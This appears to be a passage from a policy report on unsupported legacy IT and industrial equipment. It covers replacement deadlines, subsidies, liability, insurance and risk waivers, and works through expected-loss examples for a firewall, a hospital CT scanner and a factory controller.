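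Water utilities may not have enough specialists to replace their controllers by the same date. If 10,000 utilities each needed two weeks of a specialist's time, the work would occupy about 430 specialists for a year. Rushed work on a pump's control program could itself cause an outage. The card networks faced a similar bottleneck with fuel pumps and postponed their deadline.

Small owners also have little money, and computers have become more expensive because demand from AI data centres has made memory chips scarce. The higher prices affect a hospital replacing hundreds of PCs more than a utility replacing a pump controller, which needs very little memory.

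Forced retirement also creates waste. The United Nations estimated that the world discarded 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, and it could document proper collection and recycling for less than a quarter of that. A rule to scrap every old office PC would add noticeably to the total, but a rule to scrap unsupported firewalls would add much less because organisations have far fewer firewalls than PCs.

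The case for a firm deadline is strongest for edge devices. Attackers can reach them from outside and use them against other people, and the owner can usually buy a standard replacement and install it in a few hours. CISA was therefore right to start with them, and a similar rule for hospitals and utilities would be reasonable if small ones got help paying for it. For scanners and pump controllers, it makes more sense to require owners to disconnect them from the internet now, and to set a removal date only once money and a replacement are available.

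### Subsidies for replacement

On 26 October 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the health department launched Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina. Starks (2026) reports in *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* that technology companies will provide free services, supply backup devices so hospitals can keep treating patients after an attack, and help find and replace high-risk and legacy devices. The project follows a similar pilot for water utilities in Texas. Geller (2026) writes in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* that the South Carolina pilot could provide lessons for the whole country.

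Starks names companies including Cisco, Microsoft and Zscaler, which sell software, network equipment and security services. None is a major maker of scanners or infusion pumps. The pilot may well replace old firewalls and computers, but it looks less likely to replace expensive medical equipment. The office hasn't said what will happen after the six months, when a hospital may have to start paying for services it got free.

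Hospitals may also not take up the offer. In summer 2024 the White House arranged free and low-cost security help for about 1,800 small and rural hospitals, but by September only around 350 were using it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals* (2024). That was only a few months after the launch, so the final number was probably higher. But a hospital with no security staff may have nobody to fill in the application or run the free software.

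Device replacement needs public money. If each of the 1,800 hospitals needed $100,000 for firewalls and computers, the total would be $180 million. If each also needed a $500,000 scanner, that would add $900 million, which companies are unlikely to donate. Both prices are guesses.

The United States has paid for a large forced retirement before. A 2020 law led small telecom companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which the government considered a security risk. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to nearly $5 billion, so companies at first received about 40 cents for each dollar they needed. Many got deadline extensions, and Congress approved the rest of the money only in December 2024. A regulator that sets deadlines before it has the full budget should expect similar delays.

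Subsidies can reward owners who put off replacement, and others may then wait for the next programme. Funders would limit this by paying only part of the cost, and only after the owner proves that the old device is out of use. That proof also prevents the owner from keeping it connected as a spare.

### Liability and insurance

Makers would support products for longer if they had to pay for the damage that unfixed flaws cause. The EU's new product liability rules can make a maker liable if it fails to supply a security update needed to keep a product safe. Sistany notes that a company's own record showing it found a flaw, rated it and postponed fixing it would be unusually good evidence in court.

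However, the rules compensate injured people, not a utility that loses money because its pumps stop. Injured people generally have to bring a claim within ten years after the maker put the product on the market, but a controller may run for 20. Liability could also discourage makers from looking for flaws, because a flaw that nobody recorded is harder to use against them.

Making American shops liable for counterfeit-card losses got them to replace their terminals, but those losses were frequent and card networks could trace them to a particular shop. Attacks on pump controllers are rare, and intruders often erase the records that would show how they got in.

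An insurer can act before any harm occurs by charging more to cover unsupported equipment or refusing to cover it. Chubb has offered policies that give customers 45 days to patch a published flaw, after which the customer bears a growing share of any loss from it. For a device that will never get a patch, the customer's share would keep rising until it reached the policy's limit. That might persuade a company to replace the device, but a small utility might go without insurance instead.

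Insurers also have trouble seeing what they cover. They can scan a customer's internet addresses for old firewalls, but they rely on the customer's answers for everything behind them. Sistany points out that nobody reports the share of known flaws that makers leave unfixed, so insurers can't price it. A practical start would be to make cover depend on conditions insurers can check, such as having no unsupported device open to the internet.

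### Purchase contracts and longer support

Sistany considers procurement the fastest way to influence makers, because it needs no new law. Directive 26-04 already requires agencies to review their contracts. The directive doesn't bind contractors directly, but its requirements may appear in future contracts, according to Inside Privacy, a law blog.

A buyer could also ask for what Sistany calls release coverage, the share of identified flaws that a maker fixed before releasing the product. A maker that identified 200 flaws and fixed 150 would have 75% coverage and would ship the product with 50 known flaws. It could raise this figure by searching less. If it identified only 100 flaws and fixed 90, its coverage would be 90%, although it would have fixed 60 fewer. Sistany therefore wants makers to report what they scanned and how, along with the percentage.

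Contract terms can only improve future purchases, and a town that buys three controllers has little bargaining power with a large manufacturer. Towns could get better terms by buying together through a state contract that specifies how long the manufacturer will provide patches.

Lawmakers could set the support period for everyone. The Cyber Resilience Act's five-year minimum is short for industrial equipment. If a utility bought a controller in 2028 with five years of support and used it for 20 years, the controller would go without patches from 2033 to 2048. But the Act also requires makers to consider a product's expected life, so a maker of industrial controllers should have to offer much more than five years. It is too early to know how strictly regulators will apply this requirement.

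Longer support adds little to the price of products that sell in large numbers. Two engineers at $15,000 a month each cost $360,000 a year. If a maker sold 30,000 controllers, ten extra years of their work would add $120 to the price of each. For a laboratory instrument that sold 300 units, the same work would add $12,000 to each, and a small maker might stop selling it. A long mandatory support period therefore suits mass-produced controllers and routers better than specialised instruments. Buyers of those instruments may be better served by an agreement that gives them the source code when support ends.

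## When is it right to keep an exposed system running?

Better contracts will help with future purchases, but an owner still has to decide what to do with a running machine that nobody will patch. The owner can replace it now, shield it and keep it, or keep it unchanged. A rough calculation of the likely losses helps the owner choose, although some of its inputs are guesses.

### Expected loss over the remaining life

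The calculation needs the loss from a successful attack (L), the chance of one in any given year (h), and the number of years the system still has to run (T). The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − h)^T. The expected loss is therefore:

L × (1 − (1 − h)^T)

Suppose a system has six years left and would cost £2 million to replace, and a successful attack would cost its owner £10 million. If the chance of a successful attack is 2% a year, the expected loss over six years is £1.14 million, which is less than the price of a replacement, so the owner should keep the system. At 10% a year, the expected loss is £4.69 million, and the owner should replace it.

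Isolating the system from other networks can make it worth keeping. If isolation costs £300,000 and cuts the yearly chance of compromise from 10% to 2%, the expected loss is still £1.14 million. The total of £1.44 million is less than the cost of replacement, so the owner should isolate the system and keep it running.

If an attack would also cost outsiders £10 million, for example because customers lose their water supply, L doubles and the total for shielding rises to £2.58 million. Replacement is then the cheapest choice for the owner and outsiders combined, but an owner who ignores outsiders' losses will still prefer to keep the system. Sistany draws on the economic idea of an externality, in which one party makes a decision and another bears the cost. Ross Anderson applied this idea to computer security in 2001. Sistany is writing about makers who ship products with known flaws, but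 the owners of old equipment have the same incentive.

Keeping a system unchanged is the best choice less often than the example suggests. Even at a risk of 2% a year, if the same £300,000 of isolation again cut the risk by four-fifths, the isolation and the remaining expected loss would total £0.54 million, less than half the £1.14 million expected loss without isolation. Doing nothing makes sense mainly when the system is barely exposed or when protection would cost more than it saves.

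### How far to trust the result

Nobody knows h to the nearest percentage point. In the example, replacing the system becomes cheaper than keeping it unchanged once h passes about 3.7%. At 5% the expected loss from keeping it is £2.65 million, so an owner who can't tell 2% from 5% can't tell which option is cheaper. The benefit of isolation is just as uncertain. If isolation cut the chance from 10% to only 5%, the total would be £2.95 million, and replacing the system would be cheaper. It makes sense to repeat the calculation with a low and a high guess, and to trust the result only if both lead to the same choice.

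The chance of an attack can also rise during those six years, which is a good reason to review the decision. If it is 2% in the first year and 10% in each of the other five, because a new AI model has made the system's flaws easy to find, the expected loss is £4.21 million. If there is a 50% chance of such a jump, an owner who never reviews the decision expects to lose about £2.7 million. An owner who checks after a year, and replaces the system if the chance of an attack has jumped, expects a total cost of about £1.7 million. The saving of £1 million assumes that the owner notices the change before attackers exploit it and can replace the system at once.

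Replacement is rarely that quick. In 2019 GAO identified the ten federal systems that most needed modernising, and agencies had finished only three by February 2025, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). GAO has also reported for decades that federal IT projects too often fail, overrun their budgets or finish late. If replacing the example system took three years, and the old one stayed exposed at 10% a year until then, the total cost would be £4.71 million, slightly more than never replacing it. An owner who decides to replace a system therefore usually needs to shield the old one in the meantime. The new system will also have flaws, which the example ignores.

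Other simplifications make keeping the system look cheaper than it is. The formula counts at most one successful attack and leaves out the cost of maintaining old equipment, which can be high. Trendall (2024) reported in *Cabinet Office signs six-figure deal for dashboard to track progress* that the UK Cabinet Office was spending more than £7 million a year on maintaining four high-risk systems and reducing their risks.

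The example also counts the whole £2 million as a cost of the next six years. If the owner will need a new system in six years anyway, and the new system would last 20 years, then buying it now uses up six years of its life, worth about £0.6 million. On that basis, replacing the system would be better than keeping it unchanged even at 2% a year. The full £2 million is the right figure only if the service itself will end in six years, for instance because the plant is closing.

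### Deaths, shared flaws and the danger of removal

A separate limit on the risk of death is safer than putting a price on deaths and adding it to L. British transport planners use a price of roughly £2 million for each death prevented, but with any such price, a large enough saving can outweigh a death, and the people at risk have no say. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as the highest risk of death that an industrial hazard should normally impose on a member of the public. If h is 2%, a system meets that limit only if a successful attack would have at most a 1 in 200 chance of killing any particular person. An owner who can't show this should add a safeguard that works without the computer, or stop using the system.

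The formula also treats each device separately. If a utility has 60 identical controllers, each with a 2% yearly chance of a successful attack, it should expect 1.2 successful attacks a year. If the attacks are unrelated, staff will usually have only one or two stations to run by hand. If one exploit works on every controller, the average may be the same, but the utility faces a 2% yearly chance of losing all 60 at once. Neighbouring utilities with the same controllers may then be hit too and unable to lend staff.

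The Australian Signals Directorate's *Managing the risks of legacy IT* warns that old systems pose a much higher risk together than individually, and tells security chiefs to report the combined risk to management regularly. Otherwise, a manager who signs 60 separate forms, each accepting a small risk, may accept a very large one without realising it.

Taking a system out of service can also hurt people. If a hospital unplugs its networked patient monitors, nurses have to check each patient in person and may take longer to notice that someone is getting worse. The owner should compare this harm with the harm an attack could cause.

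### Risk judgements that assume expensive attackers

A risk estimate from a few years ago probably assumed that an attack would take a skilled person a long time. According to Sistany, the clearest example is Common Criteria, a certification scheme that allows a product to keep a known flaw if exploiting it is hard enough. The evaluator adds up points for the time, expertise, product knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need.

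Under the scheme's general method, a flaw that takes an expert three months to exploit scores 10 points for time and 6 for expertise. Moderately difficult access adds 4, while public information and ordinary equipment add nothing. The total of 20 means only an attacker of "high" ability could exploit the flaw, so a product certified to withstand "moderate" attackers can keep the flaw. If an AI model lets a proficient person do the same work in a week, time scores 1 and expertise 3. The total falls to 8, which puts the flaw within reach of "basic" attackers, the weakest category.

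A certificate isn't reviewed again just because attacks get cheaper, so Sistany wants evaluators to record what they assume an attacker's time costs and set a date to check that assumption.

AI does not lower every score. An attack on a smart card may require laboratory equipment and possession of the card, which a model does not provide. Certificates that rely mainly on an attacker needing access or equipment are probably less outdated than those that rely on an attacker needing time and skill.

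Sistany's argument applies equally to a "low" rating in a company's risk register and to the low-risk flaws that CISA lets agencies leave until a system's next major upgrade. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that AI has sometimes combined several known low-risk flaws into a serious attack. It also says that attacks on products past end of life have been fairly rare, and mostly carried out by governments, because the exploits took so much effort to build. It expects AI to make such attacks feasible for all kinds of attackers. An owner who estimates h from past attacks will therefore probably underestimate it.

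### Official guidance on legacy IT

Official bodies mostly regard keeping an unsupported system running as a temporary measure. The Australian Signals Directorate describes replacement as the only long-term solution. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Obsolete products* tells owners to set a timeline for replacement, document temporary protections and review those protections regularly. It also warns that AI-driven vulnerability discovery is shortening the time software stays secure, which sometimes ends well before official support does.

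NHS England's *Data Security Standard 8 Unsupported systems* (2023) accepts that hospitals can't upgrade everything. It asks them to run supported operating systems on at least 95% of servers and 98% of desktop computers, and to show that they have analysed the rest and made informed decisions about them, taking value for money into account.

The UK government has tried to make such decisions comparable by scoring each system's risk. Under the Central Digital and Data Office's *Guidance on the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework* (2023), a department rates a system from 1 to 6 on seven measures of likelihood and from 1 to 5 on six measures of impact. For likelihood and impact separately, it averages the mean score and the highest score, then multiplies the two results. A system that scores 16 or more out of 30 is "red-rated" and needs urgent attention.

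The framework scores danger to life and harm to outsiders separately from the department's own costs, which improves on the simple formula. But averaging the scores can hide a serious danger. A system that is out of support, has known flaws, could kill people and would badly embarrass the government scores only about 15.5 if it gets the lowest mark on everything else. Exposure also counts for little, because any unsupported system gets the maximum score for that measure, whether it is on the open internet or in a locked room with no connections.

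In August 2026 the UK government changed its definition of legacy IT to focus on unacceptable risk or burden rather than age. Under the *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, a system that crosses the threshold on any one of seven criteria is legacy, even if it does well on the other six. A review can find that a system is acceptable, that it will become legacy within 12 months unless the department acts, or that it is already legacy and needs urgent work. The thresholds depend on how much risk the system's risk owner is willing to take, and the owner may accept risks that other people would bear.

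### What a record of accepted exposure needs

An owner who keeps running a system with unfixed flaws should record the name of the person who accepts the risk, the reason, an expiry date, the events that would reopen the decision, and a tested plan for working without the system.

The named person should be senior enough to pay for a replacement. NHS England says that a hospital's senior information risk owner should personally confirm the risks of its unsupported systems and that the hospital is treating or tolerating them. *Legacy Systems at the U.S. Postal Service* (2024), an audit by the USPS Office of Inspector General, found that the Postal Service had a list of 3,245 devices with outdated operating systems, but some entries did not say which system the device belonged to, and in those cases nobody was responsible for the risk. The Postal Service's plan for reducing the risks had no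 completion dates. Its managers disagreed with the findings and said they balanced risks against protections and business needs, but did not give the auditors documents to support this.

The written reason should include the estimate of h and the assumptions about attackers behind it, so that a successor can check them. On the expiry date, the owner should have to disconnect or retire the system unless someone makes the case for renewal, much as Worldpay's certificates expired within months unless the company asked again in public. Events that reopen the decision early could include a published exploit, an attack on the same model elsewhere, a new network connection, or the departure of the only engineer who understands the system.

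Staff should test the plan for working without the system by switching it off for a shift, at a time when they can safely switch it back on. If they can't cope without it, an attack would cause a larger loss than the owner assumed.

Even an organisation with clear forms may not fill them in. The US tax agency (IRS) requires either a corrective plan or a signed "Risk Based Decision" when staff miss the deadline for fixing a flaw. Auditors found that the IRS had met this requirement for overdue software flaws but not for some overdue flaws in system settings, partly because its internal rules contradicted each other (TIGTA's *The IRS Made Some Progress Implementing Effective Protection for the Platform* (2025)). The IRS also said it had too few qualified staff to fix them all on time. Sistany warns of the opposite failure, in which an organisation keeps excellent records but fixes little, because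 records cost less than fixes and are the part outsiders can see.

### Do waivers become permanent?

Critics of waivers can argue that an expiry date means little if managers always renew the waiver. Sistany observes that a postponed flaw goes back in the queue behind newer work and people rarely reconsider it, so the delay becomes permanent without anyone deciding it should.

The US electricity grid provides the best evidence. In 2008 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) asked for a process that would let grid companies obtain exceptions from security rules their old equipment could not meet. It wanted each exception to have senior managers' approval, regular reviews, and a timeline for ending it, unless the company could justify having no timeline. By June 2024, 329 approved exceptions covered 11,051 devices and systems, and at most four of the exceptions had an upcoming expiry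 date, according to the *Annual Report on Wide-Area Analysis of Technical Feasibility Exceptions* (2024) from NERC, which writes the grid's security standards. Companies justified 294 of the exceptions by saying compliance was not technically possible, and only three by cost and two by safety.

Companies terminated 44 exceptions in the year to June 2024, mostly because they had replaced the equipment. At that rate, clearing the 329 would take more than seven years even if no new ones were approved, and regional bodies approved 31 that year.

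NERC reports that the exceptions have not harmed the grid's reliability and that alternative protections provide security comparable to full compliance. This judgement comes partly from the bodies that approve the exceptions, so it is not independent. Many of the exceptions are also for fairly narrow rules, such as a limit on wrong password guesses. The figures are therefore good evidence that exceptions meant to be temporary last longer than intended, but weak evidence about how much harm that does.

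The grid is moving to a looser system. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approves rules that apply some requirements only "per system capability", so a company can decide for itself that a device cannot comply. The standards take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). In its earlier proposal, FERC had worried that letting companies use such exceptions without reporting them would end meaningful oversight. In the final rule, FERC stresses the need for oversight, consistency and alternative protections when a company uses an exception (FERC). The change should reduce paperwork, but companies that want their exceptions to expire will probably have to set the dates themselves.

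Renewing a waiver should be harder than getting it approved the first time. The owner should redo the calculation with a current estimate of h, and a more senior person should sign each time. If the waiver was granted for lack of money, the renewal should also require a budget for the replacement.

### An unsupported office firewall

Suppose a small office could replace its unsupported firewall for £2,000, including installation, or keep using it for three more years. If a break-in would cost £50,000, replacing the firewall is worth it when the yearly chance of a break-in is above about 1.4%. The real chance is probably higher, since anyone on the internet can send traffic to the firewall and attackers look for unsupported ones.

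The office should replace the firewall now. It can't cheaply shield the firewall, which has to face the internet, because putting a second one in front would amount to replacing it. Attackers could also use the exposed firewall to attack other people. CISA, the FBI and the NCSC recommend prompt replacement, and advise owners to install the latest supported software version until they can replace the device. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security would allow an obsolete firewall only during a short, managed transition. A 30-day waiver should be long enough to order and install a new one, and the office can switch off remote administration from the internet on the first day.

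### A hospital scanner

The rural hospital discussed earlier has only one CT scanner, which depends on an unsupported version of Windows. NHS Digital's *Step 2. Create a mitigation plan* warns that a medical device's flaws may remain for as long as the device is in use, and that fairly unskilled criminals may be able to exploit them.

If the hospital removes the scanner now, it will have none for the six months (about 182 days) it takes to buy and install another. If it keeps the scanner for six years, with a 2% yearly chance of an attack that disables it for three weeks, it would lose an average of 2.4 days of scanning in total. Even if one such attack were certain, the hospital would lose only 21 days. Removing the scanner before a replacement is ready makes sense only if an attacker could do something worse than disabling it, such as altering images or using it to reach the rest of the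 hospital.

The hospital can make those attacks less likely by isolating the scanner. NHS Digital's *Step 3. Apply mitigations to reduce the likelihood of compromise* recommends closing the routes by which malicious data reaches medical devices, including email, web browsing, file shares and removable media. The scanner still has to send its images somewhere, so the hospital would allow that one connection. It should shield the scanner, keep it, and start raising the money for a new one. The record might look like this:

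| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | Senior information risk owner, signed 1 December 2026 |
| Reason | The maker offers no supported software, and removal would leave the hospital without CT scans for six months |
| Protections | One permitted connection, to the image archive; no email, web browsing or USB sticks |
| Expiry date | 1 December 2027, with a funding decision on the new scanner due by June |
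| Events that reopen the decision | A published exploit for this model, an attack on one elsewhere, or any new connection |
| Plan for working without it | Ambulances take suspected stroke patients to the next hospital; last practised in October 2026 |

### An isolated plant controller

Suppose a factory controller runs a mixing tank and has no network connection. Replacing it would cost £400,000, including lost production, and sabotage would cost £3 million. If the yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.5% and the controller has ten years left, the expected loss is about £150,000, so the factory should keep it. If a contractor adds a modem and the yearly chance rises to 10%, the expected loss becomes £1.95 million, and the factory should remove the modem or replace the controller.

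The case for keeping the factory's controller running depends on it staying isolated, and air gaps often don't last. NHS England calls the standalone computer a "myth", partly because people carry files to such machines on portable drives. It also lists, as an excuse, the claim that software is too old for anyone to bother hacking. The factory should name the people who may connect a laptop or USB stick to the controller, and any permanent connection should automatically cancel the factory's acceptance of the risk.

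The formula leaves out ordinary breakdowns, which may be more likely than an attack. For industrial systems, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends keeping spare equipment and enough trained staff to restore a known working setup. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests switching on an old system only when it is needed, but warns that ageing hardware may not start again. If the factory mixes this product for only a few weeks a year, it should test a spare controller before switching off the old one between batches.

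If a wrong mixture could release toxic gas, the tank needs a physical interlock even when an attack is unlikely, such as a mechanical valve that limits how much of each chemical can enter. With the interlock in place, the factory could accept the exposure for three years at a time and replace the controller during a planned shutdown to lose less production.
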